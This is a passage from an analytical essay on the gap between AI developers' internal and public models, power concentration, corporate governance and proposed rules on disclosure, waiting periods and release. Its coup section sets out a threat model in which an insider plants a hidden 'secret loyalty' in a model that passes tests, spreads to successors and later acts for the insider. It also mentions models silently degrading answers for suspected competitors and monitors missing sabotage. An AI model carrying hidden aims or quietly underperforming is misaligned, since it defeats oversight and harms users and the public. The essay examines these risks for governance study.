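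| Rate of progress | Release lag | Gap at the end of the year | Improvement in public models that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 4.8 points | 29 points |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 9.7 points | 58 points |
| Unchanged | Doubled | 9.7 points | 24 points |
| Doubled | Doubled | 19.3 points | 48 points |

In the last row, public models improve by 48 points, compared with 29 the year before. Customers would see AI getting better faster than ever, even though the gap between internal and public models has quadrupled.

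Public scores can show faster progress after a delay, because the resulting models eventually reach the public. By METR's main estimate, the rate of progress has nearly doubled since October 2025. If the next few models stay on the steeper line, that will be evidence against a single jump at Mythos. Tests will also have to get harder, since METR says scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum.

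To tell whether the lag is growing, outsiders would need to know when most of the developer's staff could first use each model and when the public could, if ever. METR collected the staff date only for Anthropic's models. So far the evidence for a longer lag is much weaker than the evidence for a faster rate. The public waited 15 weeks for Fable 5, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out only about a month after OpenAI had planned to release the model it shelved.

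## When does a lead in AI become concentrated power?

OpenAI's unreleased olympiad model gave the company a clear lead in mathematics in 2025, but no power over anyone. A year later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent a letter that took Anthropic's best models off the market. His authority came from export law and didn't depend on having a better model.

A developer can be well ahead of the public and still be a long way from imposing decisions that others can't check or reverse.

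### What a lead needs

The size of the lead needed to concentrate power depends on what the lead is used for, since a few points on a capability index matter most when they take a model past a threshold. The lead must also last long enough to be used. A hacker may need only hours to get into a network, while a manufacturer needs years to build and fill a factory, so a three-month lead might be plenty for the hacker but useless to the manufacturer.

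The lead must also be exclusive, because otherwise the people it is used against can buy similar help. And whoever has it needs enough chips to act at scale. A thief who copied the best model's weights but owned only eight chips could get excellent advice from it, while a developer with a million chips could use it more like a workforce.

Finally, somebody has to turn the model's work into power over other people. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes economic power, the authority of laws and institutions, physical force, control over what people accept as fact, and influence over how they interpret those facts. A model that proves theorems provides none of these directly. Even influence needn't end in disaster, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone predicting disaster has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction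 fail.

Anthropic came fairly close to meeting these conditions in one field in early 2026. For about six weeks before Project Glasswing, almost no one outside the company had access to Mythos Preview, and the company had enough chips to keep it searching for software flaws. That was probably long enough to break into many systems. But breaking into a ministry's computers doesn't give someone control of the ministry, and the police, the courts and other governments could all have responded.

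The five conditions aren't independent. If they were, and each had an even chance of holding, all five would hold about 3% of the time. But automating AI research well before its rivals might make a developer's lead larger, longer-lasting and harder to copy. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the extreme version in *AGI and World Government*. In that scenario, the first project to build AGI decides for a time what happens to the world. The project could give power back by sharing the model, but that would be its own choice. Forethought calls this scenario speculative and thinks it depends on how fast, large and concentrated the acceleration is.

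### Seizing a state

A coup normally needs many people. Soldiers have to move and officials have to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse or leak the plan. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work.

A lead in AI might become concentrated power in several ways. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that openly obey one person. A small group inside a developer or government could keep for itself a model that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Someone at a developer could also give a model a secret loyalty.

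A secret loyalty would begin when an insider who controls part of the training process gives a model a hidden aim. The model would behave well in tests, and the developer would then use it to help train its successor, giving it a chance to pass the aim on. The government would buy the developer's systems for its armed forces because they were the best available. Once enough weapons and communications depended on them, the systems would act together for the insider. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

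The weakest step is the handover, because armed forces would have to give AI systems weapons or command with too few people able to stop them, and without anyone discovering the loyalty beforehand. A cautious army might also buy from several developers so that one insider couldn't reach all of its systems. Exclusive access has a different weakness, because even a brilliant plan for taking the capital requires some kind of force there. Hacking and persuasion might supply part of that force, but it's hard to say how much.

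Wide access to chat products wouldn't do much about secret loyalties. If a billion people used a disloyal model, researchers would have more chances to notice something odd, but a well-hidden aim might appear only when the model was used in a command centre. Public access would help more against a group that relied on having the only good model, because journalists, judges and opposition parties could use similar AI to investigate and organise. But their AI would need roughly the same abilities as the group's, and hacking is one of the abilities that developers restrict most.

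### Outgrowing everyone else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom says that an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead is great enough for complete world domination. People usually imagine this domination being achieved through war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could achieve it through economic growth, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm.

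If two countries both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. An American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. Forethought argues that this could stop once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. Output could then buy more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Its illustration uses this formula:

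Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here *Y₀* is the starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the bigger economy grows faster. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and the other at 40, and they neither trade nor copy each other. When the first reaches 600, the second has reached only 100, and the leader's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%. When the first reaches 6,000, its share is 98%.

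Countries do trade, and those that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half to begin with. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could plausibly get there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and it suggests that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Eight times a quarter is impossible, but multiplying the present ratio of 1 to 3 by eight gives 73%.)

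No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade would be painful. Forethought imagines everyone's output falling to a third. But if output were doubling every year or faster, a government might accept that loss to gain permanent dominance, or avoid most of it by withdrawing from trade gradually.

Forethought is much less sure that a leader could stop others from copying its technology. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a chart of how results improved with test-time compute, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers can also distil a model they rent. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would probably earn the most by helping foreign manufacturers, such as German companies building robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated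 effort to block such sales. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) aims for American dominance partly through technology exports, which would help other countries keep up.

The route also depends on an economic acceleration that most economists don't expect, as Forethought acknowledges. If it happened, a temporary leader might make its position permanent by taking resources in space, because only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

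A single company would have a harder time. Forethought supposes that a company gets a monopoly on frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion of robots, factories and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. But Forethought estimated that it would double about once a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion in those nine months. The essay's author now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because AI might improve itself a great deal before the race to build robots begins. Even then, the government would have to let a company build up more industrial strength than any country.

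Wide access to AI would hinder this route to concentrated power more than any other, because selling AI abroad is one of the main ways that technology spreads. But the German manufacturer would need agents that can do engineering work, not just a chatbot, and permission to use them on products that compete with the seller's.

### When nobody needs workers

People could also lose power without any developer having a lead. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies have reason to look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and can vote a government out or revolt. If AI does the work more cheaply, the economic reason disappears. A parent may still want a human teacher for their child, but the state no longer profits from having educated workers, so it has less reason to pay for the school.

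The comparison is with countries that live off oil or minerals, which tend to have more poverty and slower growth than countries with varied economies, partly because their rulers don't need a productive population. But outcomes vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled throughout that period by an autocrat who had taken power in the 1970s. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

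*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the broader argument that people could lose influence over the economy and the state without anyone planning it, because a company that refuses to replace its staff loses to one that does. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. The economy mostly makes what people want because people earn the money and spend it. If wages shrink, people have less influence over what gets made, and companies increasingly produce for one another and for AI systems. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to voters. Companies also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have protected workers.

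Drago and Laine expect the owners of AI to do well, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners might lose control, because AI systems would make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to oversee. They also distinguish a relative loss, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from an absolute loss, in which AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

The weakest step in both arguments is the one from a bad incentive to a bad outcome, since people don't need a wage to vote. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, yet its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable, well-run democracy when it found the oil, and research that Drago and Laine cite suggests that other countries with fairly high levels of democracy also avoided the political damage oil can do. Drago and Laine reply that few states are as well governed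 as Norway. Unlike AI, oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People in them watch their influence disappear and don't organise, although workers and voters have often fought over new technology. Workers and voters may even act early, because people respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done. This is a good objection to the idea that the loss of influence is inevitable, but it doesn't establish who would win the fight. Strikes lose much of their force once an employer can run the business without the strikers.

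Giving everyone a chatbot wouldn't prevent this. If every translator has the same excellent translation agent, their clients have it too and may no longer need to hire them. Owning part of an AI company, or some of the chips, would protect a translator's income better than a free account.

Wide access to the strongest systems might still matter for political power. Drago and Laine write that bronze was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it, while iron armed whole populations and spread power more widely. Open-weight models look more like iron, and a frontier model that only its developer can run more like bronze. The comparison is loose, since a downloaded model still needs chips to run.

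### Are a few months enough?

On the available figures, Anthropic's internal models are between two and a half and five months ahead of its public ones. That is a short time in which to build an industry or take over a country. But the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves itself very quickly. The leader might then have vastly superhuman systems while its rivals had roughly human-level ones.

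Drago and Laine expect a slower process, in which progress still needs robots and real-world data, so the first developer to start recursive self-improvement wouldn't get a very large lead. The doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR estimated is much smaller than the speedup in Aschenbrenner's explosion. Three months at the doubled pace might be enough for a hacking campaign, but not nearly enough to outgrow the world.

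Secrets also leak, and other developers copy what works. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, on the forum LessWrong, replies that leaks would largely stop once AI replaced the research staff, because there would be nobody left to bribe or hire away. On this view, a country with a long enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe") could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it. No company is in that position now, and the people who direct research at OpenAI and Anthropic still change jobs.

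Good public models also give people a way to defend themselves. A town council can look for security flaws in its own software, and a reporter can read 10,000 pages of procurement records in an afternoon. But defence often requires action by someone else. The backlog of unfixed flaws after Glasswing shows that knowing about a weakness can be of little help when nobody has time to repair it. The seller also decides what a public model will refuse to do.

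Releasing every model to everyone might be worse than concentration. If a billion people had a model that could design a dangerous virus, and one in a million wanted to use it that way, a thousand people would be trying. Konwinski takes such dangers seriously in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, but argues that safety comes from correcting errors, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Correcting errors works better for a faulty aircraft part than for a virus, because the designers can recall the part.

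The conflict is also limited to certain capabilities. Withholding advanced virology from the public takes very little power from citizens, since hardly anyone needs it to hold a government or company to account. Hacking is a harder case because the same ability could help a small group take control of a state's computers and help everyone else keep that group out.

### The same three months in two markets

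Competition is usually the best reason to think a lead won't turn into power, but that depends on whose models the competitors use. Suppose a developer's best model is three months ahead of everyone else's. In one market, its three rivals train their own models and use them for their own research. In the other, the rivals rent the leader's model because their own are poor at research. Assume that everyone progresses at the same pace at first, and that the rivals who rent would work half as fast without the leader's model.

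| | Four near-equals | Rivals that depend on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| The leader doubles its price | Customers can move to a model three months behind | Rivals pay, or do worse research |
| The leader cuts its rivals off | Their research continues as before | Their research slows by half |
| The lead after a year without access | 3 months of progress | 9 months of progress |
| Time rivals would then need to reach the level the leader has at that point | 3 months | 18 months |

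Both markets start with the same score on any capability index. In the second, the rivals make six months of progress in a year while the leader makes twelve, so the lead grows from three months to nine. At that pace, the rivals would need another eighteen months to reach the point where the leader ended the year.

A leader may influence rivals without cutting them off, because a rival that fears losing access might avoid the markets the leader cares about. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a large state can draw smaller trading partners into depending on it and then turn that dependence into political power. The leader could also make its model worse without telling anyone. Konwinski recalls that Anthropic adopted a policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems,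 and reversed it after researchers learned of it and complained. A rival that didn't know about the policy might have blamed its own researchers for the poor results.

Rivals depend on the leader only up to a point. If it charges too much, they can switch to an open-weight model and train it further. The leader usually depends on suppliers too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and *Artificial Intelligence* finds that concentration increases further up the supply chain. A cloud company or chipmaker might therefore be able to restrain a developer more effectively than a rival developer can, though it might want something in return.

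### One Western project or several?

Some people want to merge the West's leading AI efforts into a single project, usually under close government supervision. A merger would stop Western companies from racing one another and neglecting safety to get ahead, and the government could guard one set of model weights with its best security. It would also remove competitors that might otherwise hold the project accountable.

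Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a single project would probably be worse because of the power it would concentrate, but stresses how uncertain this is. Competing companies have to sell good AI to many people at a reasonable price, and a single project wouldn't have to. Fewer outside experts would be able to spot a secret loyalty in its AI. The project would also be closer to the government, if only because there is one president to deal with. The government could require the project to share its models and submit to oversight, but it could later drop those policies, whereas a company that stops selling loses its customers to a competitor.

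The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling America's chips could increase its lead over China and give it time to slow down before the most dangerous stage. It could also prompt China to merge its own projects, blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, or try harder to steal the weights. A single project has fewer systems to protect but is a more tempting target.

Much of the disagreement comes from how people rank the dangers. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept a good deal of concentrated power to end the race. Others think it is worth waiting a few years for the best AI if centralising prevents something worse. The counterargument is that even a brief imbalance could make it easier to set up a dictatorship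 that lasts much longer.

More than one project could develop AGI. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still cover their costs. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having several projects would remove much of the worry about a single dominant one. The projects would have to be independent, however, because four developers that all follow the same government's instructions would provide much less protection than four that can refuse them.

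### Who decides inside a developer?

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, shows who formally controls one frontier developer. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that its trustees use to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Neither share gives its holder any profits.

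Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%. According to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. They could affect the outcome if most of the founders can't agree, because the founders' share then follows the public vote. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their company for 90 days.

The founders can keep this control while owning very little of the company. Judging by Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven has about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still a majority of the vote.

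The trust is the main check on them, since they can't choose most of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust could elect only one of five directors at its launch, and that its share rose to a majority over time. The trust now has one empty seat and four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors.

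A group with the right to appoint most of a company's directors may still lack a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), describes the company's board in early October, before the public offering. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three. The other three directors were the chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. If the board split three to three, the chief executive had the deciding vote.

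In June, Fortune (2026) described another weakness, a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of investors end the arrangement. loops found no such power in Anthropic's public charter and presumes that it is in the trust agreement, which the company hasn't published. OpenAI's structure may not be settled either. It depends partly on an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general, and a critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask to change that agreement if it made going public harder.

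Anthropic's arrangement gives the board some protection from shareholders who want to sell a dangerous model quickly, but it would equally protect a decision to keep the best model inside the company. Customers, the members of Glasswing and foreign governments have no vote on either decision. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg. They also supply Anthropic with computing power, which may give them more influence than their shares do.

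Votes govern only the decisions that reach the board or the shareholders. An insider could plant a secret loyalty in a model without owning any shares, if they had enough control over a training run and nobody checked their work.

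## What would narrow the gap, and at what cost?

Outsiders see very little of what developers do with their own models, so they can check very little of it. Some proposals would let outsiders see more. Others would slow the research that widens the gap, require developers to release a model before they build on it, or give the public more computing power and more model weights.

### What developers must already report

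California and New York have the most explicit laws on internal deployment, according to Kwon and Casper, who compared American and European rules as of January 2026. California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, adopted that December, are nearly identical on this subject. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses the risk of catastrophe from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, it must send regulators a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

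New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also makes large developers register with the state, so officials know whom to ask. California has no register, but it protects employees who report dangers. Both laws require a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to someone outside the company.

The EU AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", which seems to cover a model that helps staff with their work. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models, though the boundary is untested. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release it.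 But they don't have to submit a detailed report on the model's abilities until they put it on the market. For an internal model, European officials mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules:

- **Unclear scope.** Neither state defines "extensive" use. A developer might argue that a model used by 200 researchers isn't in extensive use, even if those 200 are building its successor.
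- **Assessments that go out of date.** A company could assess a model in January, then train it on internal code and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March it might be a very different system, but the company decides which changes are big enough to report.
- **Missing information.** Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. The quarterly reports are summaries, and neither state has an independent way to check them.

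A law could close the first gap by applying to any system that does important work for its developer, whatever the developer calls it. It could also apply once a developer has used a set number of chip-hours in total to run a model. Chip-hours are easier to measure than the importance of a system's work, but an efficient model might be dangerous while still below the threshold.

Developers' main objection to reporting more is that their methods are trade secrets. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators already handle confidential information from banks, nuclear plants and drug companies, and that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. That answers the objection to telling a regulator, but the public wouldn't learn from confidential reports how far it is behind the developers' internal models. The two states' reports concern catastrophic risk, so a developer could truthfully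 report a low risk while its internal model was a year ahead of anything on sale. Outsiders also wouldn't learn from these reports when staff first used each model.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sorts the information developers should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each, and developers could use it for both public documents and private reports to regulators. Outsiders would mostly need the information on capabilities and usage to measure the gap. A benchmark score and the date staff began using the model would reveal little about how the developer trained it. Trade secrecy is therefore a weaker reason for caution than the risk that a very high score might make rivals race harder.

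The state laws may not last. In January 2026 the US Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on frontier models but would let Congress override states on matters such as deepfakes.

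### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed within hours to do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, and proposes requiring them by law at every frontier developer.

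METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic without trying its unreleased models. An embedded evaluator could measure the gap directly by running the same tests on the internal and public models on the same day, and could also check whether the company follows its own rules. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

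An evaluator who sees everything may still be able to publish very little, as METR found at Anthropic. A law that guaranteed access wouldn't necessarily guarantee the right to publish. If evaluators could publish even just the size of the gap each quarter, in points and in days, outsiders would know much more than they do now.

The White House has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

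1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it reaches models before release. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must do this. But the findings go to the company's own board, and the accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The case for a voluntary accord is speed, since six competitors signed this one in an afternoon, whereas Congress might take years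 to pass a law. But a company could drop out just when it had something to hide.

The Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the framework for federal reviews is confidential. In September a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

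### A wait before building the next model

Amodei's November essay also proposes a law requiring developers that train a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. An agency could later make the wait much longer. The aim is to draw a line somewhere between ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and models that build their own successors without human involvement.

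*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, for each model that "advances the frontier". The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

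The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, likes the idea but thinks the proposed wait is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to one training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues during that time. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

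Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's.

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The earlier figures allow a rough estimate: if having Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6 makes overall progress about 17% faster, researchers who go without it for 60 days lose only about nine days (60 − 60 ÷ 1.17). This loss recurs with each new model and grows as the models contribute more to research.

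Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and four months is much shorter than that. He would presumably reply that the agency can extend the wait. The underlying disagreement is about how long it takes to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slower progress. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research soon and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and it prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

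Amodei's phrase "significantly greater" is another weakness, because a developer could improve its internal model a little every week and argue that no single update was significant. Kwon and Casper found the same problem in the reporting laws. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

The US government may already have something like a waiting period. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, under the government's framework for reviewing models before release, companies would have to limit their own employees' access during a 30-day review. That would be stricter than Anthropic's 14 days because it would restrict all use by staff, not only research. But the framework is voluntary and secret, so it is hard to know whether any developer has followed this part.

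A waiting period does not get a model to the public. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic's staff could therefore start building with a new model after 14 days, while customers might wait for it indefinitely. Both measures are meant to make AI safer, but together they could widen the gap.

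### Release first, then build

Patel would amend Amodei's rule so that a model has to be in public use for at least 90 days before its developer can build a successor with it. Brinton proposes that developers do internal research only with models they have already released, with no further wait. Both rules would remove the release lag for research, but only Patel's would deliberately slow research.

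The table shows when Anthropic could have started using Mythos for research under each rule. It assumes that training ended just before most staff got the model in late February 2026, and that the public release date stayed the same.

| Rule | First research use of Mythos |
|---|---|
| None | Late February |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Mid-March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Late April to late May |
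| Brinton's release rule | 9 June |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | 7 September, or 26 September if the 19 days without Fable don't count |

In practice, either release rule would have changed the release date, because delaying the release to customers would also have delayed the developer's own research. The rules are meant to create this pressure to release, but it is also their biggest danger. In early June Anthropic wrote that no developer had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. If its own research had been on hold until release, it would have had a strong reason to decide sooner that the safeguards were good enough.

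Patel answers that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to use for building more powerful models. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging its successor.

The argument is strong for models that might act against their developer's wishes, like the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but weaker for misuse. A perfectly obedient model could be safe among a few thousand screened employees yet dangerous when a billion people can use it and a few of them want to make a virus. Preventing misuse is partly a different problem from preventing the model from misbehaving, so a company might reasonably solve misbehavior first.

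Ninety days of public use without incident wouldn't prove that a model is safe for research. The LessWrong user AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's essay mostly persuasive but doubted that public use would show this. A chatbot that behaves well when it plans holidays might behave differently when it can start training runs. Public use would still uncover some problems that a company's own tests miss, and the company would have time to fix them before the model built anything.

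### Would a restricted version be enough?

Patel's rule would let the developer add safeguards against hacking and bioweapons to the public version, which might even refuse to do frontier AI research. Under the rule, Anthropic could use Mythos for research as long as Fable had been on sale for long enough.

If the rule is meant to let people know what is coming and benefit from it in their ordinary work, Fable mostly achieves that. It does much less if the aim is for citizens to be able to defend themselves against a group with a powerful hacking model, because Anthropic's safeguards withhold the hacking abilities they would need.

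A version that refuses AI research would almost entirely defeat one purpose of the rule, because the lead that matters most for recursive self-improvement is in AI research, and only the developer's staff could use the model for that. A university team couldn't check the company's claims about automated research. A compromise might be to let vetted academic and government researchers use the model for AI research, as vetted security firms can use Mythos for hacking.

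Any release rule would also have to define what counts as release. Otherwise, a developer could comply by pricing a model at $10,000 per million tokens, allowing each customer one request a day, or selling it only in a single small country. Even now, most ChatGPT users don't have OpenAI's best model. A workable rule would need a maximum price or a minimum number of users, and a regulator to adjust these limits as models change.

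The rules also restrict only one use of a private model, which is building a successor. A developer that never released its best model could still use it to trade shares, plan a lobbying campaign or look for flaws in other companies' software. Some of those uses could give a small group power over others.

### Helping rivals abroad

A model on sale in America soon reaches China, through resellers or false accounts if necessary. Patel suggests that the public version refuse AI research, to stop foreign developers from using it to speed up their own work during the wait. These refusals wouldn't stop distillation, which works with ordinary answers about programming or mathematics. Limiting how much each customer can extract would help a little, but it would also make the model less public.

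The delay itself could be a bigger drawback. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed models on sale by about four months. Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day wait is also about four months, so Chinese developers might catch up completely if they kept going at full speed. Patel's rule would probably be a bigger setback, since its wait is longer and starts later.

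The real loss may be smaller, because American developers' unreleased models are further ahead than the ones they sell, and because Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down if those models arrived more slowly. Brinton thinks American companies could keep their lead under his rule. Amodei would also tighten controls on the chips China can buy, and Mowshowitz supports three bills in Congress meant to do this. Lifland's group doubts that one country's measures can gain nearly enough time, so it wants an agreement with China.

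### Sharing the chips

Public computing programmes give researchers chips or cloud credits they couldn't otherwise afford. The US started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and SB 53 created a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That is large for a university machine, but OpenAI was using about 320 times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

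Public clusters are unlikely to train a frontier model, and governments that buy chips for them must compete with other buyers for a scarce supply. Checking companies' claims takes much less computing power than matching their models, so a government could instead pay for academics to use AI agents, though the academics would still be limited to the models that companies sell.

In the essay *Three Observations* (2025), Altman floated the idea of giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" to use a lot of AI, though he thought that making AI as cheap as possible might also work. The year before, he had talked about giving everyone a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or donate.

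An equal share of the world's AI computing power would be small at present. At the end of 2025 the world had perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents running, or about one for every 500 people. Each person would get the use of one chip for just under three minutes a day. That would be plenty to answer a question about a tenancy, but not enough to run a team of agents. About 870 million people would have to pool their shares to match what OpenAI was using.

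A computing budget that people could pool or sell would give them some bargaining power, which a free account doesn't. The main objection is that a developer who hands out the budget can also shrink it or limit it to a weaker model. People with a legal right to a share would be in a better position, but a government would have to take that computing power from somebody, and the developers' own research would be an obvious source. According to a leaked investor letter that Patel cites, more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

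### Sharing the models

More organisations could join trusted access programmes. The June executive order already encourages developers to give some operators of critical infrastructure a model 30 days before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers could give the same early access to universities, newspapers and foreign security agencies, with published criteria for access and a way to appeal refusals.

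Admitting more organisations to an access programme raises the chance of misuse or theft. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of letting the model be misused or stolen. With 200 members, the chance that it happens at least once is about 2%. With 100,000, it is close to certain. Logging every request and closing accounts quickly would limit the damage, but a programme that admits everybody who needs the model will also admit some people who would abuse it.

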